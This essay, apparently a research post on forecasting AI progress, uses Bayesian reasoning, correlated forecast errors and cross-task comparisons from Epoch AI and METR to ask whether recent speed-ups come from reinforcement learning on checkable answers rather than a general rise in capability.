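A forecaster can be right about a trend without knowing what produces it. Suppose there are three accounts of AI progress: a single recipe keeps improving, new recipes keep replacing old ones, or progress levels off in 2026. If the chance that time horizons double again on schedule is 70% under each of the first two accounts and 10% under the third, then seeing them double multiplies the odds of each of the first two against the third by seven. It doesn't change the odds between the first two. People who defend extrapolation by pointing to its record therefore have good evidence against an early plateau, but no evidence that a single recipe produces the trend.

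The record also provides less independent evidence than the number of forecasts implies, because forecasts that fail for the same reason are closer to one failure than to several. Todd's questions nearly all cover the same 18 months, and one cause, such as better reinforcement learning, could have raised results in mathematics, programming and revenue together.

On the benchmarks, nearly all forecasters underestimated progress. If a fixed recipe had been improving along a known curve, careful forecasters should have erred in both directions. Underestimates are what to expect when methods improve after forecasts are made, which agrees with Epoch AI's two separate lines. The objection to extrapolation was therefore half right, because the old curve did not show how the next recipe would perform, but the people who trusted the curve expected too little progress.

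Comparing trends across tasks gives better evidence of what caused the speed-up than any single trend does. If the cause was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, progress should have sped up only on abilities that developers trained this way. Epoch AI's results fit that pattern, since it found faster progress in mathematics and programming but detected no speed-up on WeirdML. METR's results on judgement fit it too. A general rise in intelligence should have sped up progress on all of these tasks. METR could test this properly by publishing forecasts for its judgement tasks now, before laboratories find a way to train on those tasks, and scoring the forecasts in a year.
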